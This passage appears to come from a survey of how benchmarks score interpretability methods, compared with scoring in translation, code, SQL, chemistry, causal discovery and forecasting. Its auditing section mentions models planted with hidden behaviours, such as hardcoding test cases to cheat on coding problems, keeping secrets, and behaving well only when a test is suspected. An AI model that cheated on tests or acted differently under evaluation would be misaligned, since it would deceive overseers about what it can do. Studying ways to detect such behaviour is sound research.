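A low score can also be misleading, because the user may have used a good tool poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs where they offered the agent unscaffolded text completion, it never used the tool. In another case, the hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were an excellent clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and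 missed it.

Scores also depend on which features are chosen. Simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders on *AxBench (2025)*, a benchmark for steering a language model's output to express a chosen concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and name the features, and sparse autoencoders then came close to the benchmark's reference score from LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. The original result therefore partly measured how well people had picked features out of the autoencoder. However, relying on labelled data removes much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders, which can find features without it.

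Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. These explanations would look useful on a benchmark that used only a weak predictor.

One remedy is to score the tool's output directly as well as the final result. Zhong and colleagues did this by checking which fields appeared in the agent's stated rule. They used F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. On models with no explanation, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4% but raised prediction accuracy by less than 5 points. The agent often identified the right fields but not the exact cut-offs. However, F1 compares the rule with an answer key, so a rule that names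 different fields scores lower even if it predicts the model equally well. Scoring by accuracy avoids this problem, which is its main advantage.

### What counts as a fair baseline

AuditBench compares tools as someone might really use them, so they don't all get the same information. Its sparse autoencoder tool read activations from 50 generic prompts. The scaffolded black-box tools could write new prompts each time the agent gave them a hint, so they had more chances to trigger the hidden behaviour, which may explain part of their lead.

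Pando avoids the problem by giving every method the same ten inputs. But a real auditor would choose each input after seeing the previous answer, and Pando doesn't measure whether a tool suggests good inputs.

Giving methods the same inputs also allowed Zhong and colleagues to prove a limit on how much any tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten inputs and answers, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\text{Acc}$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

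$$0 \le \text{Acc}(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much we learn about the answer from the tool's output beyond what we know from everything else. If we learn nothing new, $I$ is zero and the tool does not improve the best possible predictor.

Real predictors are not optimal, so a tool can help them even when $I$ is zero. It may only draw their attention to a pattern already in the ten answers. This probably matters in practice, because the voting trees extracted more information from those answers than the language models did. On the models with false explanations, the trees came within 0.2 points of relevance patching without using the model's internals. Relevance patching's scores track which fields the rule uses, which is better evidence that the method reads something internal.

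### Whether planted behaviours are a good test

AuditBench and Pando both rely on behaviours that researchers added with a small amount of extra training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues argue that this makes the behaviours unusually easy to detect from activations. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an auditor can often find the word by looking for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the prompt. This doesn't work for a natural behaviour like the randomNum mistake, because its cause is an ordinary part of the prompt and the auditor has to work out which part.

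They contrast their result with auditing games in which similar tools clearly helped, and they count AuditBench among these. But in AuditBench, white-box tools helped on some types of model and did harm on others. This pattern still fits their argument, because the models trained on documents were easier to audit, and earlier research found that simple interpretability methods can recover what such documents were about. On the hardest type of model, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

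As with planted circuits, negative results may transfer better than positive ones. Pando's rules use at most four clearly labelled fields, so a tool that succeeds on them could still fail when the relevant information is spread through a long conversation. Benchmarks of natural behaviours are limited too, because they can only include behaviours whose causes someone can verify. Interpretability is most valuable when nobody can verify the cause, as when a model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues accept that their benchmark is a stand-in for such cases.

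### When one explanation is enough

A user's task determines whether they need one valid explanation or all of them. Suppose a user knows that {a,c} is sufficient in the four-component network but doesn't know about b.

| What they want to do | Is knowing {a,c} enough? |
|---|---|
| Predict the output when nothing is disabled | Yes |
| Build a smaller network that does the same job | Yes |
| Predict the output after a fails | No, because b keeps it right |
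| Remove the behaviour by disabling a | No, for the same reason |
| Remove the behaviour by disabling both a and c | Yes, because every route needs c |
| Show that the network doesn't use b | No |

In general, disabling a set of components $R$ removes a behaviour only if $R$ includes at least one member of every minimal sufficient set. If $S_1, \ldots, S_n$ are those sets, the condition is

$$R \cap S_i \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i$$

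If $R$ misses one of the sets, that set stays intact and can still produce the behaviour. In the four-component network, disabling c breaks both minimal sufficient sets, and so does disabling a and b together. The condition assumes that disabling extra components never brings the behaviour back. This can fail in a real model, where some components suppress the behaviour.

Disabling the whole of {a,c} works only because the two circuits share c. If a and b could each produce the output without c, disabling all of one circuit would leave the other working. A user who has found only one circuit can't tell which case applies without testing the full network.

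Karvonen, Rager and colleagues make the same distinction for sparse autoencoders. Steering a few important features can change what a model does, even if many other features represent the same concept. But removing the concept completely by setting features to zero requires finding all the features that represent it. *SAEBench* includes both kinds of task. Its unlearning test pushes features linked to biology to negative values, then checks that the model does worse on questions about dangerous biology but no worse on other subjects. A method could pass by suppressing a few features while others still hold the knowledge.

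Its test for spurious correlations is more demanding. It starts with a classifier that should recognise a person's profession but has also learned to rely on gender. The test sets a small number of gender-related features to zero and measures how much the classifier improves at recognising profession. If other features still carry information about gender, the classifier can keep using it, which lowers the score.

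An auditor can show that a model has a hidden behaviour by finding one, but has to rule out every behaviour that would matter before declaring the model safe. AuditBench doesn't test whether an agent can rule them all out, because it plants one behaviour in each model and the agent succeeds by finding it.

A benchmark meant to reward knowledge of every route needs carefully chosen tasks. Removing the behaviour doesn't require the full set either, because someone can disable c without learning that a or b exists. Predicting the effects of ablations is a better test, but only if it includes ablations that someone with partial knowledge would get wrong. A person who knows only {a,c} makes no mistakes if the benchmark disables only d, one mistake in four if it disables each component in turn, and two in 16 if it tries every combination.

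## How other fields accept any correct answer

Benchmarks in several other fields also include questions with more than one right answer. A sentence has many good translations, a programming problem has many working solutions, and chemists can often make a molecule in several ways. The user usually needs only one of these, so a benchmark doesn't have to list them all, but it must accept right answers that its makers didn't think of. Translation researchers tried to do this by collecting more reference translations, while programming and chemistry benchmarks moved towards checking whether an answer works.

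### More reference translations

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, introduced a score that compares a machine translation with several human ones. It counts how many of the machine's words appear in a reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. A word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in any single reference. Without this rule, "the the the the the the the" would get full marks for single words against "The cat is on the mat". With the rule, it gets 2/7. If $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences that match across the whole test set, the score is

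$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is below 1 if the translations are shorter than the references and 1 otherwise.

A correct translation scores lower if its wording isn't in the references. For example, "East Asian economy" shares no two-word sequence with "economy of East Asia". Papineni and colleagues expected such losses to cancel out when a benchmark compares systems over many sentences. On a test of about 500 sentences, one human translator's score rose from 0.26 with two references to 0.35 with four. But the ranking of three machine systems and two human translators stayed the same even with a single reference per story.

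BLEU also lets a translation combine words from different references, which is riskier for circuits than for sentences. Suppose the references for the four-component network are {a,c} and {b,c}. The circuit {a,b} would get full marks for its individual components, because each appears in a reference, but it doesn't work without c.

Dreyer and Marcu (2012) avoided this in *HyTER* by comparing each translation with an enormous set of whole correct sentences. Annotators listed the alternatives for each phrase and the ways to combine them. For example, "prime minister" could be "PM" or "premier", and "the Italian prime minister" could be "the prime minister of Italy". These choices multiply, so ten phrases with eight alternatives each would give about a billion sentences. A network of phrases stores the sentences compactly, and each path through it forms one translation. With all the annotators'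 work combined, the median Arabic sentence had 21 billion translations and the median Chinese sentence had 26 billion.

The HyTER score is the smallest number of edits that would turn the machine's translation into any sentence in the network, divided by the length of that sentence. A translation one edit away from a 20-word sentence in the network scores 5%, and a perfect match scores 0%. In a test with five Chinese-to-English systems, HyTER ranked the systems in the same order as human judges did, while BLEU and two other common metrics did not.

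However, HyTER's huge networks mattered less on large samples. Dreyer and Marcu measured how well each metric correlated with the number of edits people needed to correct a translation. For single sentences translated from Chinese, the correlation was 0.71 for HyTER and 0.61 for BLEU with four references. For single sentences from Arabic, BLEU was slightly ahead. For 64-sentence documents, BLEU reached 0.97 in both languages and HyTER reached 0.96.

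Even these networks left out many good translations. When Dreyer and Marcu compared them with independent human translations, the average distance to the nearest sentence in the networks was 19% for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits involved small differences, such as an optional "the" or "this" instead of "that". Yet adding a third annotator had changed the distances by at most 1%, which made the networks look nearly complete. Similarly, if a benchmark builds its answer key by pooling circuits from several discovery methods, and a new method adds almost nothing, the key may still be incomplete because the methods all miss the same circuits.

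Human judges don't automatically solve the problem. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) discusses the concern that judges who see a reference translation mark down correct translations that differ from it. The alternative is to show them the original sentence. A language model that grades an explanation against a human-written one could have the same bias.

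### Running the program

Code benchmarks can avoid references more easily, because a computer can run the program. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested BLEU, which measures textual similarity to a reference, on programs written by Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on code. The scores of right and wrong programs overlapped so heavily that wrong programs often scored higher. HumanEval, their benchmark of 164 programming problems, therefore accepts any program that passes all the tests for its problem.

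A model can make several attempts at each problem, so they also defined pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them pass, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts that contain no working program. If 3 of 10 attempts pass, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over all problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

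Pass@k assumes that someone can tell which attempt works. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of the problems when tests were used to choose the best of 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when the model's own confidence was used. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) therefore distinguishes pass@k from pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed, which is useful when a system has to succeed every time. In the example above, only 3 of the 45 pairs contain two working programs, so pass^2 is 7%.

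Recent work still relies on tests. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) uses the share of problems whose solutions pass hidden tests as its main score. It also reports how closely programs resemble a reference, but only to monitor training, not to choose between models.

### Wrong programs that pass

A program can pass every test and still be wrong. In one HumanEval problem, the program must return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve their order. The solution passed because the original tests were too simple to reveal the mistake.

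Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found many such cases by raising the average number of tests per problem from about 10 to 764. They had ChatGPT suggest difficult inputs, made many small changes to those inputs, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. Almost every score fell, and some models changed places. These are the results with one attempt per problem:

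| Model | Original tests | Extended tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

About 16 selected tests per problem lowered the scores almost as much as all 764 did. The most useful tests to keep were the ones that had caught wrong programs by other models.

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 (11%) of HumanEval's own reference solutions. One was supposed to check dates but rejected 31 December because of a missing bracket.

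Similar problems arise in scoring text-to-SQL systems, which turn ordinary questions into SQL database queries. A benchmark can compare a query's clauses with those of a reference query, or run both queries on a database and compare the results. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) measured the errors of both methods on 21 systems. The clause comparison wrongly rejected 2.6% of queries on average, and 8.1% for one system. Comparing results on a single database led to 6.5% being wrongly accepted on average, and 11% among the hardest questions.

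To catch more wrong queries, they ran each query on several databases chosen to expose small errors. For each reference query, they generated an average of 94 near misses, each with one detail changed, such as "at least 34" to "more than 34". They then created 1,000 random databases and kept a database only if it exposed a near miss that earlier ones had not. This left an average of 42 databases per query, which together exposed over 99% of the near misses.

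In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) went further by using a solver to search for a small database on which the two queries give different results. They tested ten systems this way on BIRD, a popular text-to-SQL benchmark. Every system's score fell by between 10 and 14 percentage points. The leader's score fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, which put it in fourth place, and the third-placed system fell to sixth.

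But faulty references probably caused most of the new failures. Klopfenstein and colleagues checked 50 of the leader's queries by hand and found that only 26% of the disagreements were mainly due to an error in its query. Another 10% were due to ambiguous questions, and the rest were due to faulty references. For one ambiguous question, the reference and the system's query both returned 2 on the original database, but one counted patients and the other counted their examinations. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the original test and then failed the stricter one. The reference was faulty in 31 of these, and the systems were wrong in only two.

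Correcting the references can change the rankings even more. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the examples in a subset of BIRD, including ambiguous questions. They corrected a sample of 100 examples and reran 16 systems on them. One system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, and some systems moved nine places. The rankings before and after the correction correlated at only 0.32. Testing answers more strictly against a faulty reference can therefore make a benchmark worse.

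Text-to-SQL researchers haven't settled on one solution. *ReToolSQL* (2026) follows BIRD's official procedure, which still compares results on one database. *Iteration Without Elaboration* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether the results match, because the official rule rejects answers that have a harmless extra column or a small numerical difference. This accepts more correct answers, but the score also depends on the model's mistakes.

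### Routes to a molecule

In chemistry, retrosynthesis means working backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients that could react to produce it. Benchmarks usually take known reactions and check whether the recorded ingredients appear among a model's first $k$ suggestions. In *Re-evaluating Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus*, Maziarz, Tripp and colleagues (2023) point out that most molecules have only one or a few recorded syntheses, even when others would work. A model can therefore be marked wrong for a good suggestion that nobody has recorded. Small differences in counting also affect the results, and removing duplicate suggestions raised one model's published top-five accuracy by as much as 5.8%.

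Testing every suggested set of ingredients in a laboratory would be too expensive, so researchers use a second model instead. *Predicting retrosynthetic pathways using a combined linguistic model and hyper-graph exploration strategy* (2019) introduced round-trip accuracy, in which the second model predicts what the suggested ingredients would produce. A suggestion passes if the prediction is the target molecule.

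*RetroDiff* (2023) reports results for several models under a rule that accepts a suggestion if it matches the record or passes this check. GLN, one of these models, got its first suggestion right for 82.5% of target molecules. At least one of its first five suggestions was right for 94.0% of molecules, but only 66.2% of all its top-five suggestions were right. Another model, Graph2SMILES, was 6 points behind GLN on first suggestions and 20 points behind over all five. Some chemistry papers, including *Order Matters in Retrosynthesis* (2026), use "coverage" for the share of molecules with at least one right suggestion. This measure is closer to pass@k than to the share of all valid answers that a method finds.

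The round-trip check also makes mistakes. According to *DiffER²* (2026), one widely used prediction model predicts 91% of known reactions correctly, and it probably does worse in this role because the benchmark leaves out reagents, the additional chemicals a reaction may need. *RETRO SYNFLOW* (2025) found that another prediction model misjudged 25% of chemically valid suggestions. The rule that accepts either kind of match, which *Representation-Guided Discrete Molecular Graph Retrosynthesis* (2026) also uses, protects only recorded answers from these mistakes, so some bias towards them remains.

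The check can also be too lenient. Maziarz and colleagues note that the prediction models usually learn only from reactions that happened, so it's unclear whether they can recognise ingredients that wouldn't react. This matters more when researchers optimise for the check. When *RETRO SYNFLOW* steered its suggestions towards passing the check, fewer of them matched the recorded answer. The model may have found valid alternatives, or it may have learned what the prediction model wrongly accepts, and the round-trip score can't show which. *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (2026) reports both the round-trip score and how often suggestions match the recorded answer. It also specifies details such as how it counts invalid outputs, because different choices can make studies impossible to compare.

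### Testing how as well as what

Testing a circuit for faithfulness is the closest equivalent in interpretability to testing a program by running it, because any circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour can pass. Someone who asks for a sorting program will accept any program that sorts, but an explanation of a neural network is a claim about how that particular network works. Zhong, Yu and Klein acknowledge that their test checks what a query returns and not how it calculates it, so a query that unnecessarily combines two tables still passes.

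This limitation is much more serious in interpretability. The two compiled transformers both detect an "a" followed by a "b", so a test of outputs would accept either program as an explanation of either transformer.

A benchmark can address this by scoring predictions about ablations. It could choose the ablations the way Zhong, Yu and Klein chose databases, by generating near misses and looking for ablations that expose them. Suppose the task is to give the complete mechanism of the four-component network, which is "c, and either a or b".

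| Near miss | An ablation that exposes it |
|---|---|
| a and c | Disable a |
| b and c | Disable b |
| a, b and c | Disable a |
| c alone | Disable a and b together |
| a or b, without c | Disable c |

Running the intact network exposes none of these near misses, because they all correctly predict that the output will be right. Disabling one component at a time exposes all of them except "c alone". Testing four of the 16 possible combinations is enough to expose all five.

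Unlike text-to-SQL benchmarks, this approach doesn't need a reference that a person might have written incorrectly, because running the network shows what happens under each ablation. However, an interpretability benchmark has to restrict what counts as an explanation, whereas a code benchmark can accept a program in almost any form. Without a restriction, the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues studied would let almost any algorithm pass.

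Some tests may also be unfair because they create situations that never occur. Zhong, Yu and Klein give the example of a database of basketball results with a column for each team's score and another for whether team A won. In a randomly generated database, team A might score more points but not win. A query that finds team A's wins by comparing the scores would then fail, although it would work on any real results. Ablations can similarly produce combinations of activations that no real input would cause, and a good explanation of the network's normal behaviour may fail to predict what the network does then. Taking the replacement values from real inputs helps, but values from different inputs may still never occur together.

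## How other fields score a whole set of answers

Code and chemistry benchmarks usually give full marks for any one answer that works. Other researchers want a method to find all the right answers, or at least a good spread of them, so they score how well the returned set matches a reference set. In causal discovery, they can calculate the reference set exactly. In chemistry and information retrieval, they have to search for it, and in motion forecasting, they see only one member of it.

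### Causal graphs that fit the same data

Causal discovery means working out from data which variables affect which. The result is usually a directed acyclic graph, where an arrow from A to B means A directly affects B, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Suppose A, B and C are all correlated, but A and C are independent among cases with the same value of B. Three graphs explain this equally well: A may affect C through B (A→B→C), C may affect A through B (A←B←C), or B may affect both (A←B→C). More data of the same kind can't distinguish these graphs, but an experiment that changes B could, by showing whether A, C or both respond.

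Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and together they form a Markov equivalence class. Taeb, Guo and Henckel (2025), in *Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets*, state that two graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is two unlinked variables that both point to a third. A→B←C is a v-structure, so it isn't equivalent to the other three graphs. It also doesn't fit the data, because it implies that A and C are independent overall.

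A single graph called a CPDAG can represent the whole class. It has an arrow wherever an edge points the same way in every member and a plain line wherever its direction varies, so A–B–C represents the three equivalent graphs.

The most common score is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of links that someone would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the returned graph into the true one. When researchers compare two CPDAGs, they count the links that differ in any way. If the true graph is A→B→C, the scores are:

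| Returned graph | Fits the data? | SHD between single graphs | SHD between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B→C | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| A←B→C | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| A←B←C | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| A→B←C | No | 1 | 2 |

Comparing single graphs gives the worst score to A←B←C, which fits the data perfectly, and a better score to A→B←C, which the data rule out. Comparing equivalence classes corrects this and removes duplicates, because equivalent graphs count as one answer. *Bayesian optimization of the PC algorithm for learning Gaussian Bayesian networks* (2018) and *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) both score classes for this reason.

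The reference class is easy to get. Most benchmarks simulate their data from a known graph, and the rule above gives every graph equivalent to it. But researchers often compare a returned class with the single true graph instead, and they differ in how they treat the plain lines in the class. Suppose the true graph is a chain of 50 variables whose arrows all point the same way, and a method returns exactly the right class.

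| Treatment of the 49 plain lines | SHD |
|---|---|
| Count each one as an error | 49 |
| Draw one graph from the class at random | 24.5 on average |
| Assume that each one points the right way | 0 |

The tutorial *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) describes the strict rule in the top row, and *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) uses the lenient rule in the bottom row. The lenient rule can be exploited. If the true graph is A→B←C, a method that returns A–B–C gets a perfect score, even though the data rule out every graph that A–B–C represents.

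Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, used the random draw to compare two methods on graphs of 50 variables. FLOP returns a class of graphs, while DirectLiNGAM returns a single graph and infers the directions from the shape of the noise. On random graphs of a kind common in benchmarks, FLOP came closer to the true graph, because the classes were small and left few directions open. On chains, FLOP found all the right links but did worse than DirectLiNGAM, because many directions in the drawn graphs were wrong.

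This penalty is at least partly fair. The noise in these simulations was non-Gaussian, which is enough to determine every direction in linear models like these, so DirectLiNGAM used real information that FLOP ignored. The set of right answers therefore depends on both the data and what researchers are willing to assume about it.

Simulated data can also contain unintended clues to the correct answer. In common benchmarks, a variable's variance tends to grow from cause to effect, so a method can recover much of the causal order by sorting the variables by variance. Some researchers remove this pattern by rescaling the variables, but Kugler and colleagues point out that one such procedure also limits the simulated effects to a narrower range, where methods that rely on detecting correlations are more likely to fail. They suspect that benchmark designers can shift such artefacts but not eliminate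 them.

Even without such a pattern, a high score may not mean much, because random guesses can also score well. *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2024) compares a true graph, which has 8 of the 10 possible links between five variables, with 1,000 random graphs of 7 links each. When link directions are ignored, the random graphs have a median precision of 0.86 and a median recall of 0.75. The expected precision of a random guess equals the share of possible links that the true graph contains, so random guesses have high precision whenever the true graph is dense. Petersen recommends always reporting the score of random guesses alongside the method's score.

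### Why structural intervention distance has two values

SHD counts every wrong link equally, but some mistakes matter more than others for predicting the effects of an intervention. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) proposes counting wrong predictions instead. For each ordered pair of variables, the returned graph gives a formula for how changing the first would affect the second. SID is the number of pairs for which the formula is wrong according to the true graph. With $p$ variables there are $p(p-1)$ pairs, so the maximum for three variables is 6. If the true graph is A→B→C, then A←B→C has an SID of 3 and A←B←C has an SID of 6.

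Equivalent graphs can have very different SIDs because they predict the same data when nobody intervenes but different results when somebody does. A returned class therefore has no single SID, so Peters and Bühlmann report the lowest and highest values among its members. For A–B–C these are 0 and 6, and for a chain of $p$ variables they are 0 and $p(p-1)$. The lower bound counts the effects that the class determines incorrectly, and the gap between the bounds counts those it leaves undetermined.

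The gap can be large. In simulations with five variables and 100 data points, the classes returned by PC, a standard algorithm, had an average SID between 4.3 and 7.7, compared with 6.1 for random graphs. The random graph scored better than PC's upper bound on SID in 77 of 100 runs, but better than PC on SHD in only 8. PC seems to find links much more reliably than their directions.

SID has a loophole, because a graph that contains every true arrow has an SID of 0 however many extra arrows it has. The extra arrows add unnecessary adjustments, but the formulas stay correct. Peters and Bühlmann suggest also reporting the difference in the number of links.

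Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024) say in *Adjustment Identification Distance* that the bounds are hard to interpret and can take exponentially long to compute exactly. They get a single number by treating "this class doesn't determine the effect" as an answer that can be right or wrong. If the true class is A–B–C, a method that returns A–B–C is right to leave all six effects undetermined, so it gets a distance of 0. But if the true class is A–B–C–D, a method that returns B–D–A–C also gets a distance of 0, even though none of its links are correct, because neither class determines any effect.

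Even SHD between classes can mislead, because one change to a graph can affect whether the directions of many other links are determined. In an example with 11 variables, Taeb and colleagues compare two candidates with a true class. SHD puts the first 11 changes away and the second 2, yet the first fits simulated data better. Their distance counts the steps between neighbouring valid classes, which puts the first candidate 1 step away and the second 2. This distance is much slower to compute, and for CPDAGs it currently works for up to about 13 variables. *Separation-based distance measures for causal graphs* (Wahl and Runge, 2024) offers a faster alternative that compares the independences the two graphs imply.

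### The shapes of a molecule

Most molecules can take several shapes, called conformers, because parts of them can rotate around bonds. Chemists want to know all the stable ones, since a drug may have one shape in water and another when it binds to a protein. A benchmark therefore compares a set of generated shapes with a set of reference shapes.

To measure how much two shapes differ, chemists line them up as closely as possible and calculate the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) between matching atoms, in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). Let $R$ be the reference set, $G$ the generated set and $\delta$ a threshold. *ET-Flow* (2024) gives the two standard scores in their recall form:

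$$\text{COV-R} = \frac{1}{|R|}\,\Big|\{\, r \in R : \min_{g \in G} \text{RMSD}(r,g) < \delta \,\}\Big|$$

$$\text{AMR-R} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \min_{g \in G} \text{RMSD}(r,g)$$

COV-R, or coverage, is the share of reference shapes that have a generated shape nearby. AMR-R, which some papers call the matching score, is the average distance from a reference shape to the nearest generated one. Swapping the reference set $R$ and the generated set $G$ gives the precision forms, COV-P and AMR-P. COV-P is the share of generated shapes that have a reference shape nearby, and AMR-P is the average distance from a generated shape to the nearest reference one.

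Suppose a molecule has three reference shapes and a method generates four, with these distances in ångströms:

| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Generated 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Generated 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Generated 4 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

At a threshold of 0.75 Å, the method covers references 1 and 2, so COV-R is 2/3. Three of the four generated shapes are close enough to a reference, so COV-P is 3/4. AMR-R is (0.3 + 0.6 + 1.2)/3, or 0.70 Å, and AMR-P is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.2)/4, or about 0.63 Å.

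Generated shapes 1 and 2 are near-duplicates. The second adds nothing to recall, but removing it would lower COV-P to 2/3. A method can therefore raise its precision by repeating a shape that is likely to be correct, so precision is only informative alongside recall.

Recall has a different weakness, because generating more shapes can only raise it. Benchmarks usually limit this by fixing the number of shapes. *Particle Guidance* (2023) follows the common rule of generating twice as many as the reference set contains. But a method can still try any number of shapes before choosing which to submit. One baseline used RDKit, a standard chemistry program, to produce about 2,000 shapes per molecule, then grouped similar ones to get a small, varied selection. *Infinite Physical Monkey* (2023) argues that comparing this baseline with neural networks was unfair unless the networks could also generate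 2,000 shapes and select from them.

Coverage also depends on the threshold. At 1.3 Å instead of 0.75 Å, the method in the example would score 100% on both forms of coverage. *EVA-Flow* (Yan, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 Å for molecules in water, 0.75 Å for isolated molecules and crystals, and 2.0 Å for molecules bound to proteins, so the same coverage score means different things in different settings. The paper also plots coverage over a range of thresholds, which shows whether the ranking of methods depends on the threshold.

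The reference shapes usually come from CREST, a program that simulates a molecule's movements to look for stable shapes. *GEOM* (2020), the dataset behind many of these benchmarks, describes how CREST refines the shapes it finds, separates distinct shapes from duplicates, and discards any whose energy is too high. For citronellal, a small molecule, CREST found all 15 lowest-energy shapes known from experiments.

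But a search doesn't always find the same set. In *FastCREST* (2026), repeated conventional CREST searches ended with between 1 and 82 conformers. Each search keeps only shapes whose energy is within a fixed range of the lowest it found, so a search that finds an unusually stable shape may discard many that another search would keep. A method's recall could then depend heavily on which search produced the reference set.

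### Questions with several answers

People often ask ambiguous questions without noticing. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024) gives the example "Where is the telephone area code 571 located?", where the person might want a list of cities, a list of counties or a general area. *AmbigQA* (2020) introduced the task of finding every plausible answer to such a question and rewriting the question to fit each one. Its dataset has 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. According to *Answering Ambiguous Questions via Iterative Prompting* (2023), annotators built the reference sets by searching Wikipedia for as many answers as they could find.

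The usual score for the answers is F1, which combines precision and recall. If a system returns $n$ answers, the reference set has $m$, and $t$ of them match, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{n+m}$$

If the reference set has three answers and a system returns two of them plus a wrong one, F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. The benchmark has to count different wordings of an answer as one answer, or a system could get credit twice for "New York City" and "NYC". And if the annotators missed a correct answer, a system that finds it loses precision.

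F1 also rewards some guesses that are probably wrong. Adding an answer that has probability $q$ of being a new match changes the expected score to $2(t+q)/(n+m+1)$, which is higher whenever $q$ is more than half the current F1. A system with an F1 of 0.6 can therefore raise its expected score by adding any answer with more than a 30% chance of being a new match. That may suit someone who wants a thorough list, but someone who needs to trust each answer would prefer a score that gives more weight to precision.

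A dataset also needs enough questions that have several answers. In a sample of 1,000 AmbigQA training questions, *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?* (2024) found that 879 had only one answer. But *Answering Ambiguous Questions via Iterative Prompting* gives a median of two answers per question, so the two papers probably counted different things. If most of the questions do have only one answer, a system that always returns one answer could score well overall without ever finding all the answers to a question that has several. Reporting scores separately for the questions with several answers would reveal this.

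### Forecasts with only one recorded future

A self-driving car has to predict where other cars and pedestrians will go over the next few seconds. A car approaching a junction might turn left, turn right or go straight on, so a good forecast includes several paths. But the benchmark records only the path the car took. Researchers therefore allow a method to predict $K$ paths, and they score only the best one.

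If $y_t$ is the real position at time $t$ and $\hat{y}_{k,t}$ is the position on predicted path $k$, the two usual errors are

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_{k,t} - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE}_K = \min_{k} \lVert \hat{y}_{k,T} - y_T \rVert$$

minADE averages the error over the whole path, while minFDE uses only the endpoint. A third score, the miss rate, is the share of cases where no predicted endpoint is within 2 metres of the real one. The definitions vary slightly between papers. *Recover to Predict* (2026) uses the formula above for minADE, but *LANet* (2025) first picks the path with the best endpoint and then averages the error along that path, which can only give an equal or higher number.

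Best-of-$K$ scoring doesn't penalise a method for including paths that the car could have taken but didn't, or paths that make no sense, so scattering guesses works well. Suppose a car is equally likely to end up anywhere along a 20-metre stretch of road. A single guess in the middle is off by 5 metres on average, and misses by more than 2 metres 80% of the time. With five guesses spaced 4 metres apart, the closest is off by 1 metre on average and never misses by more than 2 metres, although the five guesses contain no more information about the driver. Near-duplicates waste guesses, because two similar paths cover little more than one.

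*Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that these scores become more biased as $K$ grows. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) notes that several researchers have questioned the approach, but keeps it so that its results can be compared with those on other datasets.

One partial remedy is Brier-minFDE, which requires a probability $p$ for each path and adds $(1-p)^2$ to the endpoint error of the best path. The five scattered guesses would each have a probability of 0.2, which adds 0.64 and makes their average score 1.64, still far better than the 5 for a single confident guess. The penalty cannot exceed 1, so it matters mainly when methods already have small errors.

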